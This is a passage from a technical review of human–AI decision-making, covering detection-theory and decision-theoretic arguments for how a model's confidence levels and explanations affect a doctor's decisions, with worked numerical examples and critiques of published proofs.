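The figure is the same when no arrest is coming, so team accuracy rises to 81.5%.

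A weaker model might report its four levels with probabilities of 0.06, 0.17, 0.29 and 0.48 before an arrest, and the same probabilities in reverse order when no arrest follows. Alone it is right only 77% of the time, but with four levels the team reaches 80.2%. A hospital could choose this model, which is three points less accurate, and still make slightly more accurate decisions than with the better model's bare verdict. But a doctor who is only 60% accurate has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which is too low to outweigh even the first model's weak levels. She should accept that model's prediction every time, so the extra levels add nothing.

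| Model alone | Doctor alone | Team with bare verdict | Team with four levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 80% | 81.5% |
| 77% | 70% | 77% | 80.2% |
| 80% | 60% | 80% | 80% |

The gain in the first row is fragile. The doctor overrules the model's verdict in 19.5% of all cases, rightly in 10.5% and wrongly in 9%, for a net gain of 1.5 points. If she thought she was 70% accurate but was really 65% accurate, the same policy would be right in 79.25% of cases, which is worse than accepting every verdict.

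### The theorem and its proof

To prove a general result, Varshney and colleagues use Chernoff information, which measures how easily someone can tell two probability distributions apart. For messages with probabilities p₁, p₂, … under class 1 and q₁, q₂, … under class 0, it is

C = −log min Σ pⱼ¹⁻ˢ qⱼˢ

where the sum runs over the messages and the minimum is over values of s between 0 and 1. The sum measures overlap. It equals 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when no message can occur under both classes, so less overlap gives a higher C.

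Their main theorem is that the message and the doctor's observation together carry more Chernoff information when the message has more levels. The proof uses a standard inequality to show that merging two bands, which adds their probabilities, raises the overlap unless both bands have the same likelihood ratio. At s = ½, levels 3 and 4 of the example contribute √(0.30 × 0.15) + √(0.50 × 0.05) = 0.37 to the overlap. Merged into a single "yes", they contribute √(0.80 × 0.20) = 0.40. A black box's two bands are mergers of an interpretable model's finer ones, so its messages overlap more.

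One step of the published proof is wrong. Varshney and colleagues write that the Chernoff information of the pair is the sum of the Chernoff information in each observation, because the two observations are conditionally independent. The sum is correct for any fixed s, because the overlap of the pair is then the product of the two overlaps. But each observation has its own best s, which is unique, as *Revisiting Chernoff Information with Likelihood Ratio Exponential Families* (2022) shows, and the pair has to use the same s for both observations.

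An example with two imaginary alarms shows that Chernoff information need not be additive. Alarm A never sounds falsely but misses half of all arrests, while alarm B catches every arrest but also sounds for half of the other patients. After n independent readings, the probability of error with either alarm alone shrinks as ½ⁿ. With both alarms, the doctor remains in doubt whenever A has stayed silent and B has sounded every time. This happens with probability ½ⁿ whether or not the patient has an arrest. The error therefore shrinks no faster with both alarms than with one, whereas it would shrink as ¼ⁿ if Chernoff information were additive.

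The theorem still holds because the merging inequality holds for every s. For each s, finer levels give a smaller overlap than coarser ones. Multiplying by the overlap of the doctor's observation, which is the same in both cases, preserves that order. The product is therefore smaller for finer levels at every s, so its minimum over s is smaller too.

The proof also uses bands of equal width and assumes that the larger number of levels is a multiple of the smaller. According to a footnote, other cases need only more bookkeeping, but this is false for fixed bands of equal width. Suppose a model's risk estimates are always either 40% or 60%. Two equal bands separate them, but three equal bands put both in the middle one, which makes the message useless. More levels are sure to help only if they subdivide the old ones or if someone chooses the dividing lines well, as the original set-up requires.

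### One decision or many?

Chernoff information, C, measures how quickly the probability of error can fall as observations accumulate. *Applications of Information Theory* (2016) states that with n independent observations from the same distribution, the lowest achievable probability of error shrinks roughly as e⁻ⁿᶜ as n grows. A higher C therefore means a faster decline over many observations of the same patient. Varshney and colleagues use Chernoff information to conclude that the probability of error in their network is larger with two levels than with more, but this doesn't follow for a single decision.

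Higher Chernoff information does not always make a single decision more accurate. For the doctor who is right 60% of the time, four levels raise it as much as they do for her more accurate colleague, yet the team's accuracy on one decision stays at 80%. If she and the model each take two independent readings of the same patient, the team is right 83.2% of the time with verdicts alone and 87.4% with four levels. The extra detail helps here because two readings can conflict, and the levels show which one is stronger.

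For a single decision, finer levels are guaranteed only to be no worse, because a doctor who combines evidence perfectly can always ignore the extra detail. She does better only if some level is weak enough for her own contrary evidence to outweigh it. Her evidence must therefore sometimes be strong compared with the model's, so the argument is strongest for experts and weakest for novices.

### Does a printed probability count as interpretable?

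A black box could easily print its estimated risk next to its verdict. It would then be interpretable by the theorem's definition, though the doctor would understand no more about how it works. Varshney and colleagues concede that their abstraction does not distinguish a black box with a coarsened score from "a truly human interpretable classifier", and say they do not mean to equate more levels with more interpretability.

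Under conditional independence, the likelihood ratio contains everything in the model's measurements that bears on the decision, so in this theory the ideal message is that single number. A doctor who knows the exact ratio gains nothing from also learning the reasons for it, such as that lactate raised it.

A model's reasons become useful when the theorem's independence assumption fails. Suppose two patients have the same high score, one because of lactate and the other because of falling blood pressure, and the doctor knows that the laboratory spoiled both blood samples. She can't tell from the scores alone which patient's risk to discount, but she can from a list of the measurements that influenced each score. Her knowledge about the samples affects how far she should trust the model's measurements, which is the kind of connection the theorem rules out. This example is a better argument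 for interpretability than the theorem. Varshney and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller theory would have to include people's ability to examine errors tied to particular features.

The theorem also assumes that the person decides last. If the doctor in the example entered her opinion into the system, and the system combined it with the exact level, the result would be the same 81.5% without her understanding anything. Engineers have studied which of two sensors should make the final decision, and Varshney and colleagues report that it is often, though not always, the less noisy one. They quote the psychologist Daniel Kahneman as saying that people and machines can be combined "provided the machine has the last word!" A hospital may have legal or moral reasons to leave the decision with the doctor, but those reasons don't come from the detection-theory argument.

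### When doctor and model share evidence

Two opinions are worth much more together when they are independent. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and a model each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from one of them means a 6.5% chance of disease, but independent flags from both mean an 83.1% chance, even if neither gives a reason.

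In a hospital, though, doctor and model often read the same chart, so the second flag may largely repeat the first. Varshney and colleagues conjecture that their main conclusion would still hold. The "no worse" version does hold for an ideal doctor, since she can ignore whatever doesn't help. But she would have to know how her errors and the model's are related, and a doctor at the bedside usually won't. Earlier engineering work on dependent sensors assumed that the designer knew the relevant joint probabilities, according to *Distributed Bayesian Detection Under Unknown Observation Statistics* (2012).

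Amin and colleagues work out what happens when the person gets this wrong. They imagine a large pool of separate clues about some quantity, such as a patient's true risk. The doctor has seen some of the clues and the model has seen some, and the overlap is the share of the model's clues that she already has. She makes one mistake, known as correlation neglect, which is to treat the model's estimate as independent of her own and so count the shared clues twice. Her expected squared error is then

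1/T + 2 × overlap × a / T²

where a is the model's precision (one divided by the variance of its error) and T adds up the precision of the model, the doctor and what was known beforehand. The second term is the price of double counting.

Any model, however weak, helps the doctor if she already knows less than half of its clues. If she already knows more than half, a weak model makes her decisions worse. The table applies the paper's formulas to an overlap of 67%, with the precision of both the doctor and the prior knowledge set to 1.

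| Model's precision | Error of doctor alone | Error of model alone | Error of doctor with model | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.500 | 0.714 | 0.510 | Doctor alone |
| 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.526 | 0.488 | Doctor with model |
| 1.3 | 0.500 | 0.435 | 0.463 | Model alone |

Complementary performance, in which the team beats both partners, appears only in the middle row. With these settings, it disappears once the overlap exceeds 75%. Amin and colleagues argue that improving a model leaves the overlap about the same, provided the model keeps drawing on the same pool of clues. If so, a better model moves the hospital down the table, and eventually the doctor only makes the result worse, unless she learns to use the model better.

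An informative message can thus do harm when people combine evidence imperfectly, a possibility the detection-theory argument leaves out. But the same analysis suggests a use for explanations. If the doctor can see that the model has already counted the raised lactate, she may avoid counting it again. Amin and colleagues recommend displays that separate new information from what the person already knows.

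### Limits on attention

More levels also take more effort to read. Varshney and colleagues accept that a very large number of levels no longer represents interpretability well, and they assume that the number is small. Economists study this problem as rational inattention, in which a person weighs the benefit of information against the mental effort of absorbing it. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that a rational person may choose a less informative signal because it is easier to process.

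*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats the effort of absorbing a signal as proportional to how much the signal reduces uncertainty about the outcome. By that measure, the four levels in the worked example take about 24% more effort to absorb than the verdict alone (0.345 bits against 0.278). The extra detail raises the 70% accurate doctor's accuracy by 1.5 points but doesn't improve the 60% accurate doctor's.

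A model's advice can also change how much work people do themselves. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) studies advice that arrives before a person decides whether to gather her own information, which takes effort. She may sensibly gather less, and her final decision can be worse as a result, even though she is better off when the effort she saved is counted.

Suppose a doctor with no other information about a patient can perform an examination that is right 90% of the time, but she will do it only if it adds at least 15 points of accuracy. Without a model she would be guessing, so she examines everyone and is right 90% of the time. If a model gives her a verdict that is 80% accurate, the examination would add only 10 points, so she stops examining patients and accuracy falls to 80%. If the model instead reports the four levels from the worked example, she can skip the examination at levels 1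 and 4, where it would not change her mind, and perform it at levels 2 and 3, where it adds 23 points. Accuracy is then 90.5%, with fewer than half the examinations. The more detailed message helps far more in this invented case than in the original example because she can use it to choose which patients to examine.

### Is the most accurate model the best partner?

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, study a similar division of labour. For each case, a person sees the model's recommendation and its confidence, then either accepts the recommendation or solves the case herself. A correct decision earns 1, a mistake costs b, and solving the case costs her an effort of c. If she is right with probability a when she solves it, she should accept whenever the model's confidence is at least

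a − c / (1 + b)

A person who never errs, with a deduction of 0.5 for effort and a penalty of 1, ignores the model's recommendation when its confidence is below 0.75, so its accuracy on those cases doesn't matter. A model that is less accurate overall can therefore lead to better joint decisions if it is correct with confidence above 0.75 in more cases.

The logic is sound, but the experiments support it only weakly. Bansal and colleagues trained models directly for the team's payoff and compared them with models trained in the usual way on four real datasets. They used no human participants and calculated the payoffs for the perfect person just described. On data about hospital deaths, a linear model's expected payoff, calculated from its own stated probabilities, rose from 0.694 to 0.760, but the payoff from its actual right and wrong answers fell from 0.800 to 0.765. The actual payoff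 fell on all four datasets, for both linear models and neural networks.

On the credit-risk and reoffending data, the retrained models had a payoff of exactly 0.5, which is what the perfect person gets by solving every case herself. The training had apparently made the models so unsure that nobody would accept their advice. The researchers also searched exhaustively through linear models with two variables and found some with a higher actual payoff, but on the real datasets the improvement was never more than 0.007.

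Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, reach the same conclusion in a way closer to the detection-theory argument. They separate a model's accuracy from its metacognitive sensitivity, meaning how well its confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. Let h be the person's accuracy and m the model's, and let d be the gap between the model's average confidence when right and when wrong, measured in standard deviations on a log-odds scale. If the person switches to the model exactly when its answer is more likely to be right than hers,

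team accuracy = h[mΦ(r) + (1 − m)Φ(r + d)] + m[1 − Φ(r)]

r = (logit h − logit m)/d − d/2

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and logit is the logarithm of the odds. The first term covers the cases where she relies on herself, and the second those where she correctly accepts the model's answer.

If a person is right 70% of the time, the formula gives a team accuracy of 83.2% with a model that is 80% accurate and has a d of 1, and 86.2% with a model that is only 75% accurate but has a d of 2. This reversal is much larger than the one in the four-level example. It cannot happen when the person is only guessing, because she should then accept every answer, and the team's accuracy depends only on the model's. Li and Steyvers assume an ideal user who knows how reliable each confidence score is, so their figures are upper limits. They also found such a reversal in a small experiment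 with coloured dots.

Both results favour informative confidence scores. A black-box model can provide these, so the results don't show that anyone needs to understand how the model works.

### Conditions for complementary performance

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, make no assumptions about how people reason. They record only whether the person's first judgment, the model's output and the final decision were right. If the person keeps any answer on which she and the model agree, two comparisons follow from this bookkeeping:

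- The team beats the model if the person overrules it rightly more often than wrongly.
- The team beats the person if she gives way to the model rightly more often than wrongly.

In the worked example, the doctor rightly overrules the model in 10.5% of cases and wrongly overrules it in 9%, so the team is 1.5 percentage points more accurate than the model alone. She rightly gives way to the model in 15% of cases and wrongly gives way in 3.5%, so the team is 11.5 points more accurate than the doctor alone.

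Across seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found what they call a dominance trap: when a model is far better than its users, they become less willing to correct it, and the team no longer does better than the model alone. The example of the 60% accurate doctor shows that this need not be a mistake, since a perfectly rational person so much less accurate than the model would also stop correcting it.

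Calibrated probabilities, where a model's "80%" is right 80% of the time, are not enough to tell a person when to overrule the model. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) considers fixed rules for turning two calibrated probabilities into a decision, such as averaging them or trusting the more confident partner. It proves that unless such a rule in effect always defers to the same partner, it does worse in some situations than the less accurate of the two. The only safe exception is to defer to the other partner when that partner is completely certain. Peng and colleagues attribute successful combinations elsewhere to either independence or knowledge of how the partners' predictions and the outcomes are related. Varshney and colleagues assume independence, so the theorem does not rule out their result.

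Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, show how a sensible person can make poor decisions even when a model's probabilities are calibrated. The invented figures below illustrate their result. A model estimates each patient's chance of benefiting from a treatment as 40% or 60%, and the doctor is either doubtful or hopeful. Each cell gives the number of patients who would benefit.

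| Model's estimate | Doctor doubtful | Doctor hopeful |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 240 of 400 (60%) | 240 of 800 (30%) |
| 60% | 90 of 300 (30%) | 630 of 900 (70%) |

The model is perfectly calibrated, because 480 of the 1,200 patients in the first row benefit and 720 of the 1,200 in the second. The patients the doctor is hopeful about also do slightly better than those she is doubtful about. Yet when she is doubtful, she should, counterintuitively, treat the patients with the lower estimate and not those with the higher one. The best policy is right for 68.3% of patients, compared with 65% for the best policy that never gives less treatment for a higher estimate.

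Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose that developers align the model's confidence with the person's, so that the true probability of the outcome rises with either one's confidence when the other's is held fixed. Developers can achieve this by calibrating the model separately at each level of the person's confidence. There is then a best decision policy that treats higher confidence from either the person or the model as more reason to expect the outcome. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) adds that perfect alignment lets people learn the best policy more efficiently.

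Aligning confidence is different from training a model to agree with its user, because training for agreement can reduce how much the model adds to the user's own judgment. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) proves a trade-off between matching people's judgment where they are confident and helping them where they are not. A single model trained to match their judgment can lose a disproportionate amount of its ability to help.

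A doctor may also simply not know how good a new model is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when she can be sure of gaining from one if she knows only that its predictions track the truth at least to some minimum degree. If its errors are uncorrelated with hers, or tend to go the opposite way, she can always give its prediction a small weight and be certain of reducing her expected squared error. If the errors tend to go the same way, a guaranteed gain requires

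γ < δ × (variance of her noise ÷ variance of her signal)

where γ is the greatest possible covariance between the two sets of errors and δ is the least possible covariance between the model's prediction and the truth. The more their errors coincide, the better the model or the worse the doctor has to be.

Byun and Wilder then measured these correlations for GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI. On a benchmark of forecasting questions, the correlation between its errors and those of human forecasters was 0.96, and their cautious combination did no better than the human forecasts alone. On predictions of the results of social science experiments, the correlation was 0.22. They also tried several prompts meant to make the model think differently from people. Only a prompt for contrarian reasoning turned the correlation negative, and only on the social science benchmark. There, the combination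 had about 6% less squared error than the best forecast from the human predictions alone. Byun and Wilder conclude that developers should train models specifically to supply what people miss.

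## How much is an explanation worth to the person deciding?

In the detection-theory argument, the doctor never sees the measurements behind the model's message, so a more detailed message gives her information she could not get otherwise. But doctors often have the same evidence as the model. A radiologist who receives a model's verdict on a chest X-ray also has the X-ray, and it isn't obvious what she can gain from an explanation that a program derives from the X-ray and the verdict.

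Hullman, Guo and Ustun (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, address this case with statistical decision theory. They object that researchers usually judge an explanation by properties such as fidelity (how closely it matches the model's behaviour) without naming a decision it should improve. In their view, an explanation's value is how much it improves the expected result of a specified decision. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) started from a similar premise, that people use explanation tools to decide something, such as whether to sue a firm, deploy an algorithm or perform an experiment.

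### A biopsy as a decision problem

Anyone who applies the framework has to specify four things. The state is the unknown fact that the result depends on, here whether the patient has a disease. The actions are the available choices. The utility function scores each combination of action and state. The signals are whatever the person sees before choosing, which may include the patient's data, the model's prediction and an explanation.

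Suppose 30% of patients have the disease. A biopsy scores 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it isn't, and not doing a biopsy scores 0.5. The doctor should therefore order a biopsy whenever the probability of disease is above 0.5. If she knows nothing about individual patients, ordering a biopsy for everyone scores 0.3 on average and ordering none scores 0.5, so the baseline is the higher score, 0.5.

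Now suppose that a scan is positive for 25% of patients, and that 80% of those have the disease. If the doctor orders a biopsy only after a positive scan, her expected score is

0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.575

Nobody can do better with this scan. Hullman and colleagues call such a ceiling the rational agent benchmark, and for any signal V it is

R(V) = E[ max over actions a of E[ u(a, s) | V ] ]

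The inner average runs over the possible states s, given what the signal shows, and the outer average runs over the possible signals. The value of information is the increase in score over the baseline, and for this scan it is 0.075. A test that never erred would raise the score to 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, so the scan is worth half as much as perfect information. The benchmark gives evaluators a standard to compare real people with. A companion paper, *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), stresses that the benchmark doesn't assume people reason this well.

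An informative signal can be worth nothing for a particular decision. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, gives the example of two equally likely states and a test that is right 75% of the time. If the aim is just to name the state correctly, a second independent reading doesn't help. When the readings agree, the second one doesn't change the answer, and when they conflict, the odds are even again, so accuracy stays at 75%. But someone who should act only when she is more than 80% sure needs the second reading, because two positive readings raise the probability to 90%.

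### Why an explanation adds nothing for an ideal agent

The ideal agent in this framework knows the full joint distribution, meaning how often every state occurs together with every combination of signals. It also updates its beliefs correctly and always picks the best action. Suppose it has seen a patient's data x and the model's prediction ŷ. Most explanation methods compute their output z from x and ŷ alone, so z can take only one value, and seeing it does not change the probability of disease:

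p(s | x, ŷ, z) = p(s | x, ŷ)

The best action and the expected score stay the same. In the biopsy example, no explanation of this kind can raise the ideal agent's expected score above 0.575.

Hullman and colleagues derive this result from a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell proved in 1951. One signal is a garbling of another if someone could produce it from the other by a procedure, possibly random, that does not depend on the state. Liang gives the example of reading a test twice and forgetting the second result. A garbling can never be worth more than the original, because anyone who has the original could carry out the procedure and then act as the holder of the garbling would. Blackwell also proved the harder converse, that if one signal is worth at least as much as another in every possible decision, the other must be a garbling of it.

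The paper's informal version of the theorem requires only that one set of probabilities be a function of the other. That is too loose, because it would allow a procedure that depends on the state, which here is the patient's true condition. The result about explanations still holds, since an explanation method has no access to that condition. It also holds for methods with a random element, such as LIME, which fits a simple model to the black box's outputs on random variations of the case. The randomness is unrelated to the disease, so it adds no information about it.

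The same reasoning applies to the prediction. The model computes it from the data, so an ideal agent who has the data doesn't need the model either, as Hullman and colleagues note. Models can still be useful to doctors despite this, and so can explanations. But the result does mean that anyone who claims an explanation will improve decisions by people who can already see the data has to say what those people would otherwise get wrong.

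### Comparison with the detection-theory argument

This may seem to contradict Varshney and colleagues, whose more detailed messages can help even an ideal doctor. The two arguments make different assumptions about what she can see. In both, the gain from an additional signal Z for someone who already has signals V is

R(V and Z) − R(V)

For Varshney and colleagues, V contains the doctor's own observation and a bare verdict, but not the model's measurements. The verdict is a garbling of the four levels in the earlier example, because merging levels produces it. The reverse is not true, so the levels can add information, and reporting them raised team accuracy from 80% to 81.5%. If the doctor could see the measurements and interpret them perfectly, she could work out the level herself, and reporting it would add nothing.

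The result still holds for an ideal doctor who knows something the model doesn't. In the example of the spoiled blood samples, a list of influential measurements helped the doctor because she saw only the risk scores. If she could also see the lactate reading and knew exactly how each measurement relates to cardiac arrest, she could leave out the lactate and calculate the risk from the other measurements.

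Many real cases fall between the two arguments. A doctor may have access to a record with 300 variables but only two minutes to read it. If everything in the record counts as information she has, a list of influential measurements can only help her use that information. But she may have read only ten variables, and she could learn something new from a note that lactate is high. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether the signals include everything the doctor could look up or only what she is likely to read, and the estimated worth of the explanation may depend heavily on that choice.

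### How an explanation can help a real person

A doctor who ignores scans and never orders a biopsy scores 0.5. Suppose an explanation, such as a map that shades the suspicious part of the scan, leads her to act on half of the positive ones. Those patients are 12.5% of the total and score 0.8 on average, while the rest score 0.5:

0.125 × 0.8 + 0.875 × 0.5 = 0.5375

All the information in the map was already in the scan, but the map closed half the gap between her score and the ideal agent's.

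Hullman and colleagues describe two reasons a person might decide poorly, and an explanation might help with either. A misinformed agent in effect sees a blurred version of the data, like a tired radiologist who misses a faint shadow. An explanation that marks the shadow can help her if connecting the mark with disease is easier for her than finding the shadow herself. A misoptimizing agent has the right beliefs but chooses erratically, perhaps for lack of time. A doctor might judge every probability correctly and still order a biopsy after only 73% of positive scans and after 23% of negative ones. Her expected score would be about 0.49, worse than if she never ordered a biopsy. An explanation might help her judge whether a prediction is right and so follow good predictions more consistently.

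Someone who has no idea how the data or the predictions relate to the disease can't use either route. A shaded patch on an X-ray means little to her if she doesn't know what it might indicate. She would need a direct statement about the patient's condition, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

Information theory has an analogous problem. By a standard result called the data processing inequality, no computation on a set of data can increase the information it carries about something else. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, point out that an encrypted message and its decrypted text are equally informative by this standard, although people can use only one of them. They propose a measure that restricts the observer to a set 𝒱 of prediction rules she is able to apply:

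usable information = (lowest expected error without the data) − (lowest expected error with the data)

Both errors are the lowest that any rule in 𝒱 can achieve, measured by the logarithmic penalty common in information theory. This is the usual definition of information when there is no limit on the rules, but when they are limited, computation can create usable information.

Suppose, for example, that a disease is present exactly when one of two readings is high and the other is normal, and all four combinations are equally common. A doctor who can consider only one reading at a time learns nothing from either, because the disease is equally likely whether that reading is high or normal. If a program reports that the readings differ, she knows the disease is present, even though the report is a garbling of the readings. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*,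 apply a similar idea to a wider range of puzzles, such as how mathematicians derive new knowledge from axioms without any outside information. They too conclude that the amount of information in something depends on the observer's computing power.

These theories give a precise reason why explanations might help people, but they leave out the harm explanations might do. Xu and colleagues assume that the observer can always ignore the data, so their measure is never negative. But a doctor may find it hard to ignore a vivid image that points to the wrong place.

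### What if the doctor does not know the model?

Assuming that the ideal agent knows the joint distribution is much stronger than assuming that it is rational. A doctor might reason flawlessly and still not know how often the disease occurs, how scans relate to it, or what the model responds to.

An explanation that is a garbling of another signal probably does not become more informative than that signal just because the person deciding doesn't know how common each state is. *Prior-Free Blackwell* (2025) proposes a way to rank signals without fixed starting probabilities, and proves that whenever one signal is more informative than another in Blackwell's sense, it is also more informative in this weaker sense.

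Ignorance of the model is different. Suppose a doctor can't read the scan herself, and the model flags a patient. She thinks there is an even chance that the model responds to signs of disease, in which case 80% of flagged patients are ill. Otherwise it responds to a label that one scanner prints on its images, and only the usual 30% are ill. Her estimate is 55%, so she orders a biopsy with an expected score of 0.55. If a saliency map reliably shows which of the two the model uses, she can order the biopsy only when it responds to signs of disease. Her expected score is then

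0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65

The explanation improves this doctor's decision even though she makes no mistakes. A program computed the map from the scan and the prediction, but she could not have done so herself because she didn't know how the model worked. The map gave her information about the model, and through it about the patient. This is probably the best case for explanations within the decision-theoretic framework, but the explanation must describe the model correctly. One that only looks convincing would leave her at 0.55 or mislead her.

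### Three values

Hullman and colleagues define three quantities for an evaluator to estimate, of which only the last requires an experiment with an explanation:

- The theoretical value is what the ideal agent gains from the data, R(data) − R(nothing).
- The human-complementary value is what the ideal agent gains from the data when it already has people's own judgments, R(judgments and data) − R(judgments).
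- The behavioural value is the average score of real people who see the explanation minus the average score of people who have everything except the explanation.

The table applies these definitions to three imaginary doctors with the scan from the biopsy example.

| Without the explanation | With the explanation | Theoretical value | Complementary value | Behavioural value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
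| Never orders a biopsy (0.500) | Acts on half of positive scans (0.5375) | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.0375 |
| Orders a biopsy for everyone (0.300) | Acts on every positive scan and no others (0.575) | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.275 |
| Acts on every positive scan and no others (0.575) | Also acts on a tenth of negative scans (0.5475) | 0.075 | 0 | −0.0275 |

The theoretical value is the same in every row because it doesn't depend on the explanation, so it can't help anyone choose between explanation methods. A method that shaded random patches of the scan would have the same theoretical value as a good one. The figure is useful for deciding which tasks to test, because there is little reason to pay for an experiment if even perfect use of the data would barely improve decisions.

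Real people can also gain more than this from an explanation. The second doctor started well below the baseline, so her improvement is larger than the whole value of the scan to the ideal agent. The third was already using the scan perfectly, so an explanation could make the decisions worse but not better. The behavioural value can also be near zero. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model did not meaningfully improve average accuracy, though people relied more on the model's predictions.

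The complementary value corrects for what people already know, but it treats them as having all the information that an ideal agent could extract from their judgments, even if they use it poorly. If an evaluator records the probability estimates of the doctor who judges correctly but chooses erratically, the complementary value is zero, because her estimates already contain everything the scan shows. Yet explanations are supposed to help people like her. A low complementary value is therefore good evidence that people have the information, but not that they act on it well.

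### House prices and chest X-rays

The 2025 version of the paper illustrates the first two values with house prices. Knowing the year a house was built, its number of bedrooms and its building material would lower an ideal agent's average percentage error by 24.2 points, compared with knowing only the general distribution of prices. If the agent already had people's own price estimates, the same three facts would lower the error by only 9 points, evidently because people had taken much of that information into account.

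The revised version, from 2026, includes a medical demonstration using a large public collection of chest X-rays and hospital records. The state is whether a patient has cardiac dysfunction, and the stylized choice is whether to do a biopsy. The researchers determined the state from two blood tests, troponin and NT-proBNP, using cut-offs from medical guidelines. They trained a model to predict the condition from the X-ray and generated several kinds of explanation, including saliency maps and similar past X-rays. The theoretical value was about 0.12, roughly 25% of the baseline, and the human-complementary value was also about 0.12.

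The researchers generated the doctors' decisions with a rule-based classifier that used eight labels from radiology reports, such as an enlarged heart or fluid in the lungs. The second figure therefore doesn't directly show that the X-rays contain a lot of useful information that real doctors' decisions do not reflect. A report contains more than those eight labels, and a radiologist knows more than she writes in it. Reducing her judgment to a yes or no from a rule almost certainly discards information, which would make the complementary value look larger than it is. The demonstration shows how to calculate the two values and gives a reason to run an experiment, but it doesn't show that explanations would help radiologists.

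The 25% is also hard to interpret because it depends on the zero point of the utility scale, which is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every score would change no decision, but the gain of 0.12 would then be about 1% of the baseline. Comparing the gain with the gain from perfect information avoids this problem, since neither changes when the zero point moves. In the biopsy example, the scan provides half the gain that perfect information would, wherever the zero point is set.

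To calculate the ideal agent's score, researchers have to estimate the joint distribution from past cases, because nobody knows the true one. But every X-ray is unique, so an agent that looked up the outcome recorded for each image would appear to be always right. In the biopsy example, it would score 0.65 however poor the scan was. To prevent this, Hullman and colleagues group similar images into clusters and treat each cluster as a single signal. They choose the highest-scoring grouping whose score on the cases used for estimation is no more than 0.01 above its score on other cases.

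Clustering the data keeps the estimate from being absurdly high, but may make it too low. A radiologist could notice a detail that the clustering discards and beat the supposedly ideal agent. Hullman and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark is certain to be an upper limit only if the people in the experiment, the model and the explanation method all use the clustered data. For X-rays, that might mean showing doctors a composite of many patients' images. Few hospitals would learn much from such an experiment, so for images the theoretical value is better treated as a rough estimate than as an upper limit.

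### Whose scores?

All three values depend heavily on the utility function, which differs between the paper's two versions. The 2025 version gives 0 for a biopsy that finds disease, −100 for an unnecessary biopsy and −10 for no biopsy. With those scores, a doctor should order a biopsy only if the probability of disease is above 90%. The scan in the example never raises it above 80%, so the scan would be worthless. The revised version, like the example here, gives 1 for a biopsy that finds disease, 0 for an unnecessary biopsy and a fixed score for no biopsy.

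The table keeps the scan the same and varies the score for not doing a biopsy, which is also the probability above which a biopsy is worthwhile.

| Score for no biopsy | Best score without scan | Best score with scan | Value of scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.300 | 0.350 | 0.050 |
| 0.3 | 0.300 | 0.425 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.575 | 0.075 |
| 0.7 | 0.700 | 0.725 | 0.025 |
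| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0 |

Doctors can reasonably disagree about the right threshold. Hullman and colleagues note that doctors weigh a missed diagnosis differently for younger and older patients, and therefore propose checking every threshold. When the state has only two possible values, any decision problem is equivalent to a combination of these threshold decisions, so a signal that is worth at least as much as another at every threshold is worth at least as much in every decision.

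They also suggest reporting the lowest theoretical value across all thresholds. Their formula covers thresholds from 0 to 1 and therefore always gives zero, because a doctor with a threshold of 0 orders the biopsy whatever she learns. The calculation becomes useful if the evaluator limits it to thresholds that somebody would defend. If doctors' thresholds ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, for example, the scan would be worth at least 0.025 to each of them.

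### Interpretability as part of the utility

In this framework, simplicity matters only if it leads to better decisions. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Model Interpretability in Bayesian Framework*, Afrabandpey, Peltola and colleagues (2019) also use decision theory, but propose putting interpretability directly into the utility function.

In Bayesian statistics, a modeller starts from a prior, a set of probabilities expressing what she believes about how the data arise. Researchers who want an interpretable model often choose a prior that favours simple models. Afrabandpey and colleagues object that this confuses a preference with a belief. A doctor may like short rules, but that is no evidence that disease follows short rules, and building the preference into the prior can distort the predictions.

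They recommend two steps instead. A modeller first fits the most accurate model she can, called the reference model, without regard to interpretability. She then looks for the decision tree that minimizes

difference from the reference model's predictions + α × number of leaves

A leaf is an end point where the tree gives a prediction, and α is the loss of fidelity a user would accept to remove one leaf. The formula resembles the one for CORELS, except that it compares the tree with another model instead of with the data.

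On seven real datasets, trees fitted to the reference model were more accurate at nearly every size than trees fitted directly to the data, although the difference was not significant for the very smallest trees. This is probably because the reference model has already smoothed out much of the noise, so the tree has less of it to copy. On data about baseball players, a ten-leaf tree had an average error of 755, compared with 1,020 for an earlier method whose trees had about 15 leaves. On wine quality, there was almost no difference.

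These results support using the method to build small, accurate trees, but they don't show what the trees are worth to anyone. Afrabandpey and colleagues measure interpretability by counting leaves, but Bell and colleagues found that people can misread even a small tree. Afrabandpey and colleagues are right to separate preferences from beliefs, but they don't measure the preferences. In principle α expresses the user's preference, but in their procedure an automatic test of predictive performance selects it without consulting a user.

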